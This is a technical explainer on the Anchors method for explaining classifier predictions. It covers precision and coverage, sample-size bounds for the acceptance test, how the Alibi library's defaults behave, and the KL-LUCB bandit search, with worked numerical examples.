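# Precision, coverage and bandit-based search in the Anchors explanation method

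## What an anchor is and what precision and coverage measure

Anchors is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning classifier. It produces a short if-then rule about the input. As long as the rule's conditions hold, almost any change to the rest of the input should leave the prediction unchanged. The method treats the classifier as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on a neural network, an ensemble of decision trees or a translation system. Its explanations are local, meaning that they describe how the classifier behaves around one input. The rationale is that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still follow a simple pattern close to any single input.

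*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduces anchors with a recurrent neural network that labels reviews positive or negative. The network labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" positive, and the explanation is the rule {"not", "bad"}. While both words stay in the sentence, replacing the others almost never changes the label. For another review, which contains "not good", the label is negative and the rule is {"not", "good"}. The word "not" is in both rules, so it does not determine the label by itself.

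LIME, an earlier explanation method by the same three researchers, fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input and returns a weight for each word. It does not show how far from that input the weights still hold, so a reader who sees a positive weight on "not" in the first review may wrongly apply it to the second. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an anchor has no weights for individual words, but its conditions specify exactly which inputs it applies to.

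### The definitions

Let f be the classifier and x the instance, which is the input whose prediction needs explaining. A predicate is one condition that x meets. In the film review, each predicate is the presence of a word. In a table of personal records, a predicate might be "age between 28 and 37", and for a program that tags parts of speech, it might be "the previous word is a determiner". Predicates have to make sense to people even when the classifier works on data that people can't interpret. For example, the review network operates on sentence embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no plain meaning, but its explanation is about words.

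A rule A is a set of predicates, and A(z) = 1 means that an input z satisfies all of them. The empty rule has no predicates, so every input satisfies it.

The perturbation distribution D is the random process that varies the rest of the input to test whether it matters. For the review, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words with similar words of the same part of speech. Other ways of replacing parts of a text or image can lead to different rules. D(z|A) is the same process restricted to versions that satisfy A. Under the rule {"not", "bad"}, D(z|A) might produce "This novel is not bad", but never "This movie is not good".

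The precision of a rule is the probability that such a draw gets the same prediction as the instance:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), with z drawn from D(z|A)

In machine learning, "precision" usually means the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct. An anchor's precision doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct. If the network misclassifies a review and gives every perturbed copy the same wrong label, the rule still has precision 1, because the rule explains what the network does.

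An anchor is a rule that x satisfies and whose precision is at least a chosen threshold τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. The rule's condition is sufficient for the label with high probability, but not necessary. If "bad" is removed from the review, the label may change or stay the same, and the anchor doesn't indicate which. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit for someone who knows only that the classifier is a decision tree. Learning an anchor rules out some trees, but the remaining collection is as complex as before, where complexity means the capacity to fit random labels. If the person also knows that the tree is shallow, the anchor does reduce that complexity.

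Precision alone cannot tell a broad rule from a narrow one. Coverage does that. It is the probability that a draw from the unrestricted distribution satisfies the rule:

cov(A) = P( A(z) = 1 ), with z drawn from D

A broad anchor can reveal a lot about a model in a few words. One system in the 2018 paper answers questions about a photograph. It answers "dog" to a question about an animal in the picture, and the anchor for that answer is the single word "What". The system also answers "dog" to a nonsensical perturbed question that keeps "What" but asks about a toenail in a flowchart.

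### Both quantities worked out by hand

A hypothetical lender's classifier receives three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: whether they have a steady job, savings, and a guarantor. It approves the loan if the applicant has a job and at least one of the other two. The instance x is an applicant with all three, whom the classifier approves. The distribution D sets each fact to yes or no by an independent fair coin flip, so all eight combinations are equally likely. A draw from D(z|A) keeps the facts in A at "yes" and flips coins for the others.

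Three of the eight combinations lead to approval: job and savings, job and guarantor, and all three together. Counting combinations gives the precision and coverage of every possible rule.

| Rule | Combinations that satisfy it | Approvals among them | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Job | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Savings | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guarantor | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
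| Job, savings | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Job, guarantor | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Savings, guarantor | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Job, savings, guarantor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

With τ at 0.95, three rules are anchors: job with savings, job with guarantor, and the full list. The two shorter rules have equal coverage. Günther and colleagues note that anchors are not always unique. This matters because an applicant who receives only "job and savings" does not learn that a guarantor would have worked as well as savings.

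At τ = 0.7, the rule "job" also qualifies, with twice the coverage of the tied pair. The distribution D affects which rules qualify as much as the threshold does. Suppose D gives savings to 95 per cent of the perturbed applicants instead of half. Among applicants with a job, the classifier then refuses only those who lack both savings and a guarantor, or 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent. The precision of "job" rises to 0.975, so it becomes an anchor at τ = 0.95 even though the classifier is unchanged.

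A precision or coverage figure means little unless one knows which distribution it was computed under, and authors differ on this. Günther and colleagues define both quantities under the distribution of the data, without perturbation. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022), a mathematical study of the method for text, computes precision on perturbed copies of the document but coverage on a corpus of real documents. In one of its examples, the anchor {"great", "not", "bad", "fine"} for a restaurant review has precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12. The coverage figure means that 12 per cent of the reviews in the corpus contain all four words, not 12 per cent of the perturbed copies of that review.

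### What happens as a rule grows

Adding a predicate can only reduce coverage or leave it where it was. Every input that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one, so if p is the share of draws from D(z|A) that also meet a new predicate a, then

cov(A with a) = p × cov(A)

and p is at most 1. At the far end of this process stands the complete description of the instance. Only x itself satisfies it, every draw is therefore a copy of x, and the precision is 1 for any classifier that always gives the same output for the same input. (Predicates that are ranges, such as an age band, may leave some room even when the rule uses all of them.) Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a rule matching x exactly is always a valid anchor and of little use. For the lender it covers one case in eight. With twenty independent yes-or-no facts it would cover fewer than one in a million, and its content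 would be that this applicant gets the decision this applicant got.

Adding a predicate to a rule can lower its precision. Suppose a classifier takes two bits and outputs 1 if z1 = 0 or z2 = 1. The instance is x = (1, 1), with prediction 1, and D draws each bit by a fair coin flip. Of the four possible inputs, only (1, 0) gets the output 0, so the empty rule has precision 0.75. Adding the predicate z1 = 1 leaves (1, 0) and (1, 1), which get different outputs, so precision drops to 0.5. Adding z2 = 1 as well leaves only (1, 1), and precision rises to 1.

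The reason is that a value of 0 in the first bit would have secured the output 1 without any help. The instance gets its prediction in spite of its first bit, and fixing that bit throws away inputs that all agreed with x. The general relation is an average:

prec(A) = p × prec(A with a) + (1 − p) × q

Here q is the rate of agreement with f(x) among draws that satisfy A but violate a. In the example, p is 0.5 and q is 1, and their midpoint is 0.75. A new predicate lowers precision whenever the draws it excludes agree with f(x) more often than the draws it keeps.

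Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, treat this as the central difference between explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model. They recall from earlier work that, for a single instance, the probability of keeping the prediction is not monotone in the set of fixed features. They prove that the average of this probability over all instances never falls as the set grows. The two-bit classifier shows both facts. With no bit fixed, the average over the four possible instances is 0.625. Fixing the first bit at each instance's own value raises the average to 0.75, because the prediction becomes certain for the two instances with z1 = 0, although the probability falls for (1, 1).

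Because precision is not monotonic, a rule that contains an anchor may not be an anchor. In the example, at τ = 0.7, the empty rule qualifies and the rule z1 = 1 does not. Checking that no single predicate can be removed also doesn't prove that no smaller part of an anchor would qualify, since precision may fall below τ when either of two predicates is removed but not when both are. Bassan and colleagues connect this with a 2022 result by Arenas and colleagues. Even for a decision tree, it is NP-hard to find a set of features that meets the threshold and has no smaller subset that also meets it, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time on every large case.

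### The optimisation problem

With a threshold on precision and a preference for breadth, the search for an explanation becomes a constrained maximisation. Ribeiro and colleagues state it as follows:

maximise cov(A) over the rules A that x satisfies, subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is needed because we can't compute a rule's precision exactly for an arbitrary classifier and an arbitrary D. We have to estimate it from samples, and δ is the allowed chance that those samples are misleading. For the lender, the table gives every precision exactly, so the constraint reduces to prec(A) ≥ τ and either of the two tied rules is a solution. Realistic instances have no such table. The number of possible rules doubles with each additional predicate, so a sentence of twenty words has more than a million, and Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an approximate search.

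Precision and coverage trade off because raising the precision threshold τ can only remove rules from consideration, so the best attainable coverage falls or stays the same. An approximate search may not find the best rule and so may not follow this pattern, but measurements agree with it. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a rival tool that derives rules by constraint solving, reports results from the public Anchors library averaged over 100 test instances. As the required precision rose, the Anchors rules became longer and covered less.

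Notation for the threshold varies, which can cause confusion. The 2018 paper uses τ, Lopardo and colleagues use 1 − ε, and Sarpong and Commey use 1 − δ, where δ is unrelated to sampling error.

### From the shortest rule to the broadest

*Nothing Else Matters*, a 2016 workshop paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, presented the method under the name aLIME. It defined three measures in terms of a person trying to predict the model: coverage is how often they believe they can, precision is how often they are then right, and effort is how much work it takes them. The objective was to find the shortest rule with precision of at least 1 − ε, not to maximise coverage. The paper used rule length as a proxy for effort and noted that longer rules naturally cover less. In tests on an ensemble of 400 boosted trees for each of two datasets, two short rules chosen for their joint coverage covered 65 per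 cent of the input space for census income records and 81 per cent for hospital readmissions.

Length is an imperfect proxy for coverage. Suppose one predicate holds in 10 per cent of perturbed samples, while two others hold in 80 per cent each, independently. If the rare predicate alone and the common pair both meet the precision threshold, the 2016 objective selects the rare predicate because it is shorter, even though its coverage is 0.1 and the pair's is 0.64. The 2018 version selects the pair because it maximises coverage directly.

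The default implementation for text still uses the older objective. Lopardo and colleagues report that it minimises the number of words, because coverage takes a lot of computation and a user explaining one document often has no corpus to compute it on. Anyone who runs the code with its default settings therefore gets a short rule, though a longer rule of equal precision might have covered more.

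## Testing one rule: how many samples show that its precision exceeds 95%

A review has far too many variants to count them all, as we did for the lender, so we have to test its rules on samples. Each sample requires one query, or call to the classifier. We start with a single fixed rule because it makes it easiest to see how many queries are needed to decide whether a rule is an anchor.

### The acceptance test

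Ribeiro and colleagues don't fix the number of samples in advance, since any fixed number would be too many for some rules and too few for others. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw perturbed inputs from D(z|A) and send them to the classifier.
2. Count how many get the same prediction as the instance. The share that match is the estimate of the precision.
3. From the share and the number of draws, compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on the true precision.
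4. If the lower bound is above τ, accept the rule. If the upper bound is below τ, reject it. Otherwise draw more samples and repeat.

Suppose the rule is {"not", "bad"} and the model labels 98 of the first 100 perturbed reviews "positive". With δ = 0.05 for each bound, the lower and upper bounds on the rule's precision are about 0.925 and 0.998. The threshold of 0.95 lies between them, so sampling continues. If the count later reaches 294 out of 300, the estimated precision is still 0.98, but the lower bound has risen to about 0.954, so the rule passes the threshold.

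### Confidence bounds from the KL divergence

These bounds rest on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two yes-or-no distributions, one with probability p of a match and the other with probability q, it is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where a term of the form 0 × ln 0 counts as 0. The divergence is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. Its use in the test comes from Chernoff's inequality. If a rule's true precision is q, the probability that n independent draws show a share of p or more, with p above q, is at most exp(−n × d(p, q)). A large n × d(p, q) therefore means that a rule with precision q would almost never look this good.

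The lower confidence bound is the smallest value that the data leave plausible in this sense:

lower bound = the smallest q ≤ p with n × d(p, q) ≤ ln(1/δ)

The upper bound is the largest q ≥ p that meets the same inequality. In general no simple formula gives q, so software searches for it numerically. Alibi, Seldon's open-source library of explanation methods, uses bisection, starting from a cruder bound and halving the interval sixteen times.

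Chernoff's inequality requires independent draws. The default sampler for text meets this condition. Lopardo and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to replacing each word outside the rule independently with probability one half.

### How many samples it takes

A rule passes once its lower bound reaches τ. Putting τ in place of q gives the number of samples needed at a given observed share:

n = ln(1/δ) / d(p, τ)

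At δ = 0.05 the numerator is about 3.0. Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound, with 2(p − τ)² in place of the KL divergence d(p, τ). The table compares the two bounds for τ = 0.95 when the data are checked only once.

| Observed share of matches | Samples with the KL bound | Samples with Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.98 | 247 | 1,665 |
| 0.96 | 2,659 | 14,979 |

The first KL figure is easy to check directly. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 produces 59 matches in a row with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8 per cent. With 58 draws the probability is still 5.1 per cent.

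The figures depend on the observed share, which varies from one run to the next. After 247 draws, a rule with a true precision of 0.98 often shows a slightly lower share, and it passes somewhat less than half the time. Passing reliably takes more samples than the table lists.

Hoeffding's bound needs so many more samples because it doesn't account for the low variance of shares near 1. A yes-or-no outcome has variance q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at q = 0.95. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every q, so it allows for the largest variance everywhere. When p is close to q, the KL divergence is approximately (p − q)² divided by twice the actual variance. At q = 0.95, this is about five times Hoeffding's term, 2(p − q)². With a threshold of 0.5 and an observed share of 0.6, by contrast, the KL bound needs 149 samples and Hoeffding's needs 150.

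The KL bound's advantage over Hoeffding's is even larger for a rule with no mismatches, where d(1, τ) = ln(1/τ), which is roughly 1 − τ. The number of samples required is then roughly inversely proportional to the gap between τ and 1 with the KL bound, while with Hoeffding's it is inversely proportional to the square of that gap. Raising τ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the number from 59 to 299 with the KL bound and from 600 to 14,979 with Hoeffding's.

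### Rules close to the threshold

Rules with a precision near τ need the most samples. With an observed share of 0.951, a rule would need about 283,000 samples to pass at τ = 0.95, and each further halving of the distance to τ roughly quadruples that number. If a rule's precision is exactly 0.95, the two bounds close in on 0.95 from either side as sampling continues, and nothing in the data steadily pushes either of them across it.

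A rule with a precision of exactly 95% is an anchor by definition, but the test may run indefinitely without confirming it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in choosing between candidates, where it can take a very large number of samples to separate two rules with nearly equal precision. For that step, they suggest looser settings or a cap on the number of samples. A cap would also end the acceptance test, but someone would then have to decide what to do with a rule that has neither passed nor failed.

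### What the probability refers to

The constraint P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ is odd if read literally, because the precision is a fixed number for a given rule, classifier and perturbation distribution. If the precision is 0.93, the probability that it exceeds 0.95 is zero.

The samples are random, and a few of the possible draws make a rule with precision below τ look good. A valid test accepts such a rule with probability at most δ. This probability is taken over all possible draws, so the guarantee is about the test procedure.

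This doesn't mean that an accepted rule has a 95 per cent chance of being an anchor, because that chance also depends on which kinds of rules are tested. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rules have a precision of 1, the other 900 have a precision just under 0.95, and each needs 59 straight matches to pass. All 100 good rules pass, and so do about 44 of the others, so roughly 30 per cent of the accepted rules fall short of the threshold. If the 900 had a precision of 0.90 instead, only about two of them would pass. The wrongly accepted rules are therefore mostly those with a precision just below the threshold, which limits the harm.

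Calculating the probability that a particular rule's precision is at least 0.95 requires a prior, an assumption about how likely each precision was before sampling. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, 59 matches in 59 samples give a probability of 95.4 per cent. With the 1,000 rules above as the prior, the same data give about 70 per cent.

### Looking at the data more than once

The sample sizes in the table assume that n is chosen beforehand and the rule is tested once. The acceptance test checks the result repeatedly and stops when it is favourable, which gives a poor rule several chances to pass.

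We can calculate the effect of repeated testing exactly for the first few chances to pass. Suppose a rule's precision is just under 0.95, and the test computes the bounds after 59 samples and again after every further sample, using δ = 0.05 each time. The rule passes at 59 samples if all of them match. Otherwise, it passes at 113 samples if there has been only one mismatch by then, and so on.

| Samples | Mismatches at which the rule passes | Chance that it has passed by then |
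|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 113 | 1 | 5.8% |
| 151 | 2 | 6.4% |
| 186 | 3 | 6.8% |

The chance of error already exceeds 5 per cent at the second check, and it keeps growing as sampling continues. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, for a rule whose precision is exactly τ, random fluctuation eventually carries one of these fixed-level bounds across the threshold. The test then ends, but its result depends on chance, and the average number of samples it takes is infinite.

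An anytime-valid bound avoids this. It holds at all sample sizes at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so stopping early can't invalidate it. One simple construction divides δ among the looks, allowing an error probability of δ/(t(t + 1)) at look t. These probabilities never add up to more than δ, however long the test runs. In the formula for the bounds, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(t(t + 1)/δ), which grows slowly with t.

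If we check after every 100 samples, a rule that matches every time still passes at the first check. When 98% of samples match, the correction for repeated checks raises the number of samples needed from 300 to 600, and when 96% match, from 2,700 to 11,100. More refined corrections grow more slowly with the number of checks, but all of them still require extra samples near the threshold. Under any valid correction, a rule with precision exactly τ has at most a 2δ chance of ever being declared above or below τ, with at most δ for each.

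### Testing many rules

A search tests more than one rule, which raises the chance of error. Suppose there are 20 candidates, all with a precision just under 0.95, and each gets 59 independent samples. The chance that at least one candidate matches on all 59 is 63 per cent. If the search then picks the rule with the best record, it picks one whose samples overstate its precision.

A union bound deals with this because the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual chances. Testing each of m rules at δ/m keeps that sum at δ, even when the rules share samples. The required run of matches grows only with the logarithm of m. It rises from 59 for one rule to 117 for each of 20 rules, and to 329 for each of the more than a million rules that can be formed from a twenty-word sentence. The number of rules still makes it impractical to check them all, since 329 samples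 each would come to about 345 million queries.

Lopardo and colleagues apply a union bound of this kind in their analysis of an exhaustive search over all subsets of a document's b words. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they show that every estimated precision is within r of its true value with probability above 1 − 2^(b+1) × exp(−2nr²), where n is the number of samples per rule. Their result that small estimation errors don't change the chosen anchor requires errors below (1 − τ)/4, or 0.0125 at the usual threshold. With twenty words and a 5 per cent failure probability, this takes about 56,000 samples per rule. That is enough for a proof that covers every rule at once, but far more than anyone would use in practice.

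The 2018 paper doesn't give a formula for the acceptance bounds or a correction for checking a rule repeatedly and testing multiple rules. Its pseudocode uses the same δ for every acceptance check. If the bounds are those for a single check, the stated guarantee holds for one rule tested once, and the probability of an error over a whole search can be larger than δ.

### The test in Alibi

Alibi's test is looser than the one in the paper, and its parameter names make the difference easy to miss. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, the part of the library for tabular data, sets "threshold" to 0.95, "delta" to 0.1 and "tau" to 0.15 by default. Ribeiro and colleagues use τ for what Alibi calls "threshold". Alibi's "tau" is the bandit algorithm's tolerance, ε, which affects which candidate the algorithm chooses but not whether the chosen rule is accepted.

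The acceptance margin is a different parameter, "epsilon_stop", which defaults to 0.05. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base*, the reference page for the underlying search, describes it as a margin around the desired precision. The function that users call to explain a table row never sets it, so it stays at 0.05. A rule passes if its sample share is at least τ and its lower bound is above τ minus the margin. With the defaults, an accepted rule therefore has a lower bound above 0.90. Mistaking the 0.15 for the margin would wrongly put this threshold at 0.80.

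The margin also affects when a rule is rejected. The code stops sampling and rejects a rule when its share is below τ and its upper bound is below τ plus the margin, which is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1 at the default settings. Any rule with at least one mismatch has an upper bound below 1, so the code rejects a rule as soon as its share is below 0.95, without requiring statistical evidence.

For a fixed rule with 100 fresh samples, these conditions depend only on the number of matches. The rule passes with 96 or more and fails with 94 or fewer. Exactly 95 matches leads to another batch of 100, after which the rule passes if at least 190 of the 200 samples match. The binomial distribution gives the probability that a rule with a given precision passes.

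| True precision | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.6% |
| 0.93 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 55% |
| 0.96 | 75% |
| 0.98 | 98% |

Seldon's documentation describes the goal as a precision of at least the threshold with confidence 1 − δ, which is 90 per cent by default. A rule with a precision of 0.93 should then pass at most 10 per cent of the time, but it passes 20 per cent of the time. The claim does hold in this example for a threshold of 0.90. The test also rejects a quarter of the rules with a precision of 0.96, although they are anchors. In exchange, it ends after at most 200 samples, even for a rule whose precision is exactly τ.

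In a real search the numbers differ somewhat, because the bandit algorithm has already drawn samples for the rule before the test begins, and the code counts them towards acceptance. This saves queries, but the samples that made the rule look like the best candidate also help it pass.

When the search keeps more than one candidate per round, Seldon corrects for testing multiple rules by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln((1 + (B − 1)m)/δ), where B is the number of candidates kept and m is the number of available predicates. With the paper's settings of B = 10 and δ = 0.05, and twelve predicates, this value rises from 3.0 to 7.7, so a rule needs about 2.6 times as many samples. At Alibi's default of B = 1, the correction has no effect. Neither version of the test adjusts for checking a rule repeatedly as samples accumulate. The bandit step in the same code does adjust for this, using a value that grows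 at each iteration. For ten candidates and δ = 0.1, that value starts at about 13, compared with a constant 2.3 in the uncorrected acceptance test.

The test is stricter for the empty rule, which passes only if its lower bound is above τ itself, without the margin. This takes 99 matches out of the initial 100. If a classifier gives the same label to 98 per cent of all perturbed inputs, the empty rule is an anchor with full coverage, but it fails this check about 60 per cent of the time. The search then goes on to rules with one predicate, which need only 96 matches, and may return a condition that the prediction doesn't depend on.

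The R package anchorsOnR has the same kind of margin. Its defaults, documented in viadee's *R/anchors.R* (2019), are 0.9 for the threshold, 0.1 for δ and 0.05 for the margin. According to the documentation, the margin is there because it is usually infeasible to keep sampling until the share and both bounds lie on the same side of the threshold. At a threshold of 1, no rule could ever pass the paper's test, because no finite run of matches lifts the lower bound to 1. Alibi's underlying search defaults to a threshold of 1, with δ = 0.05. Its margin lets a rule with a perfect record pass once the lower bound is above 0.95, which brings the requirement back to 59 straight matches.

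A user can also receive a rule that failed the test. When no candidate is acceptable, Alibi logs a warning, marks the search as unsuccessful and returns the failed candidate with the highest precision, although its documentation says it returns the one with the highest coverage. The R package also falls back on the candidate with the highest precision. Such a rule has no reliable lower bound near τ, and its precision could be anywhere below the threshold.

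## Choosing among four candidate rules with the KL-LUCB bandit algorithm

The acceptance test determines whether a given rule is an anchor, but the search must first find a rule to test. In their simplest search, Ribeiro and colleagues start from the empty rule, try every one-predicate extension, keep the one with the highest precision, and repeat until a rule passes. Suppose the first round for "This movie is not bad" has chosen "not". The second round then has four candidates, which add "bad", "is", "movie" or "this".

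### One round as a bandit problem

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces several slot machines, called arms, each with its own unknown average payout. The player uses the results so far to decide which arm to pull next. Here the arms are the four candidate rules. Pulling the arm for rule A means drawing a perturbed review from D(z|A) and sending it to the classifier. The reward is 1 if the label matches the instance's and 0 otherwise, so an arm's mean reward is the precision of its rule.

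Much of bandit theory is about minimising regret, the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. That goal suits a doctor testing treatments on patients, who wants to cure as many of them as possible during the trial. In Anchors, the goal is to identify the best arm with as few queries as possible, and a query that returns a mismatch is no worse than one that returns a match. This is the pure-exploration version of the problem.

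An algorithm designed to minimise regret is a poor choice for pure exploration because it soon tests the alternatives only rarely. Kaufmann's doctoral thesis, *Analyse de stratégies bayésiennes et fréquentistes pour l'allocation séquentielle de ressources* (2014), discusses algorithms that in the long run pull an inferior arm only about ln T / d(μ, μ*) times in T pulls, where μ is that arm's mean, μ* is the best mean and d is the KL divergence. If the best rule has precision 0.96 and a rival has 0.88, this comes to about 125 pulls of the rival in the first 1,000 queries and 167 in the first 10,000. The extra 9,000 queries add only about 42 pulls of the rival, so they do little to confirm that it is worse. *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (2024) proves that any algorithm that identifies the best arm with minimal regret needs a higher order of samples.

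The other obvious approach is to sample every rule equally, but this wastes queries on rules that are clearly not the best. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, advise against it when there are more than two arms. "Racing" algorithms waste fewer queries because they drop a rule once its upper confidence bound falls below the leading rule's lower bound, but they still sample all the remaining rules equally. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, compared racing with methods that choose which arms to sample at each step, and found strong evidence in favour of the methods that choose.

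### The algorithm step by step

KL-LUCB, the algorithm that Anchors uses, is one of these methods. LUCB stands for "lower and upper confidence bounds". Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012) proposed the original LUCB, which used Hoeffding's bounds, and Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan replaced them with KL bounds. To find the single best rule, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample every candidate and compute its share of matches.
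2. Call the rule with the highest share the leader.
3. Among the other rules, find the one with the highest upper confidence bound. This is the challenger.
4. If the challenger's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by at most the tolerance ε, stop and return the leader.
5. Otherwise, sample both the leader and the challenger, update the bounds and go back to step 2.

The challenger is the rule that could still beat the current leader by the widest margin. It may have a high share of matches, or only a few samples and so a wide confidence interval.

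The confidence bounds have the same form as in the acceptance test, except that a larger number, the exploration rate β(t, δ), replaces ln(1/δ), where t is the number of steps so far. The example below uses β = ln(200t²), which is a valid choice for four rules and δ = 0.05. With this choice, β rises from 5.3 at the first step to 8.1 at the fourth.

The algorithm normally draws one sample from each of the two rules per step, but we draw 50 at a time to keep the example short. The counts are invented. We set ε to 0.1, as in the 2018 paper. Each rule contains "not" and the word at the top of its column.

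| Step | "bad" | "is" | "movie" | "this" | Leader's lower bound | Challenger's upper bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46/50 | 47/50 | 43/50 | 33/50 | 0.771 ("is") | 0.991 ("bad") | 0.220 |
| 2 | 95/100 | 88/100 | 43/50 | 33/50 | 0.830 ("bad") | 0.975 ("movie") | 0.145 |
| 3 | 143/150 | 88/100 | 79/100 | 33/50 | 0.856 ("bad") | 0.968 ("is") | 0.112 |
| 4 | 191/200 | 132/150 | 79/100 | 33/50 | 0.871 ("bad") | 0.959 ("is") | 0.088 |

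After 50 samples of each rule, "is" leads by one match. Its lower bound (0.771) is below the upper bound of "bad" (0.991), so the algorithm samples both again. After these samples, "bad" leads with 95 matches out of 100.

The challenger at step 2 is "movie" because its upper bound is 0.975, against 0.965 for "is". Its share is lower (0.86 against 0.88), but its bound is higher because it has half as many samples. Its next 50 samples include 36 matches, which lowers the bound to 0.916, so "is" becomes the challenger at step 3. After one more batch, the difference drops below 0.1 and the algorithm returns {"not", "bad"}.

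The round takes 500 queries: 200 for "bad", 150 for "is", 100 for "movie" and 50 for "this". Giving all four rules as many samples as the leader would have taken 800. The algorithm doesn't sample "this" again after the first batch because the rule's upper bound stays below 0.88. That bound rises at each step, from 0.846 to 0.879, because β grows with t. In a longer run, the bound of a rule that hasn't been sampled recently could rise far enough to make it the challenger, which protects against an unlucky first batch.

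The result doesn't yet show that {"not", "bad"} is an anchor. The rule has matched on 95.5 per cent of its 200 samples, which is too close to a threshold of 95 per cent to establish whether its true precision meets that threshold, so the acceptance test would need to draw more samples.

### The guarantee and the exploration rate

If A is the rule that KL-LUCB returns and A* is the candidate with the highest precision, then

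P( prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

To see why, suppose that the lower bound of A and the upper bound of A* are both correct. The precision of A is at least its lower bound, which is at most ε below the challenger's upper bound when the algorithm stops. The challenger has the highest upper bound of the other rules, so its upper bound is at least as high as that of A*, which is at least prec(A*). The guarantee can therefore fail only if the lower bound of A or the upper bound of A* is wrong.

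The exploration rate keeps the probability of a wrong bound below δ, even though the algorithm follows several rules and checks them repeatedly. Kaufmann's thesis gives the rate as

β(t, δ) = ln( k₁ × K × t^α / δ ), with α > 1 and k₁ > 1 + 1/(α − 1)

where K is the number of candidates. With this rate, the chance that a bound fails at a particular check is at most δ/(k₁ × K × t^α). The sum of 1/t^α over all t is less than k₁, so the total for each rule is at most δ/K, and the total for K rules is at most δ. The example uses α = 2 and k₁ = 2.5, which gives ln(2.5 × 4 × t²/0.05) = ln(200t²). This is the same kind of correction for repeated checks that the acceptance test in the 2018 paper lacks.

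### Keeping the best B rules

A search that keeps only one rule per round can't undo a bad choice, so Ribeiro and colleagues keep the best B candidates in their full method. They choose them with a version of KL-LUCB that they don't describe, but Kaufmann does in full. At each step, the algorithm puts the B rules with the highest shares in a provisional set. It then samples the rule in the set with the lowest lower bound and the rule outside it with the highest upper bound, because these two are the most likely to be wrongly placed. It updates the set and stops when the upper bound of the rule outside exceeds the lower bound of the rule inside by at most ε. With B = 1, this is the algorithm described above.

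With B = 2, this version starts from the last row of the table with "bad" and "is" as the provisional set. Within the set, "is" has the lowest lower bound, 0.748. Outside it, "movie" has the highest upper bound, 0.919. The difference is 0.17, so the algorithm keeps sampling those two rules. It draws no more samples of "bad" for now, because that rule is safely in the set. In an example from Kaufmann's thesis, the algorithm looks for the best three of six arms and draws 676 of its 1,044 samples from the third- and fourth-best arms, which are on either side of the cutoff.

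With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst rule in the returned set then has a precision at most ε below that of the worst rule in the true best B. The order of the rules within the set remains uncertain. If B is at least as large as the number of candidates, the search keeps them all. The paper sets B = 10, so the search keeps all four candidates in the example, and KL-LUCB affects the result only in rounds with more than ten candidates.

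### What close competitors cost

The number of samples depends mostly on the difference between the best two rules. Suppose both have received n samples and their observed shares equal their true precisions, μ₁ and μ₂. With ε = 0, the algorithm stops when the leader's lower bound and the challenger's upper bound meet at some value z between them. At that point n × d(μ₁, z) and n × d(μ₂, z) both equal β, so

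n = β / d(μ₁, z), where z satisfies d(μ₁, z) = d(μ₂, z)

The table gives n for a leader with precision 0.97. For simplicity it holds β at 10, although in a real run β would keep growing. The last column gives the number of samples at which the difference between the bounds falls to 0.1.

| Challenger's precision | Samples of each rule, ε = 0 | Samples of each rule, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 540 | 140 |
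| 0.92 | 1,600 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 7,600 | 230 |
| 0.96 | 27,000 | 240 |

Without a tolerance, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference in precision, so halving a small difference nearly quadruples it. If the two precisions are equal, the bounds never separate. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the algorithm stops as soon as both intervals are narrow enough, which takes about 250 samples of each rule even if both have a precision of exactly 0.97.

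The tolerance makes the choice between close rules less reliable. After 240 samples of each, a rule with precision 0.96 has a higher estimated precision than one with 0.97 roughly a quarter of the time. Choosing the wrong rule matters little in that case, since the two are nearly equally good. A rule with precision 0.92 has a higher estimate than the 0.97 rule only about 2 per cent of the time after 190 samples of each.

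Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan's bound on the number of samples uses a closely related quantity, the Chernoff information. For two yes-or-no distributions with match probabilities x and y, it is

d*(x, y) = d(z, x) = d(z, y), where z is the value between x and y that makes the two divergences equal

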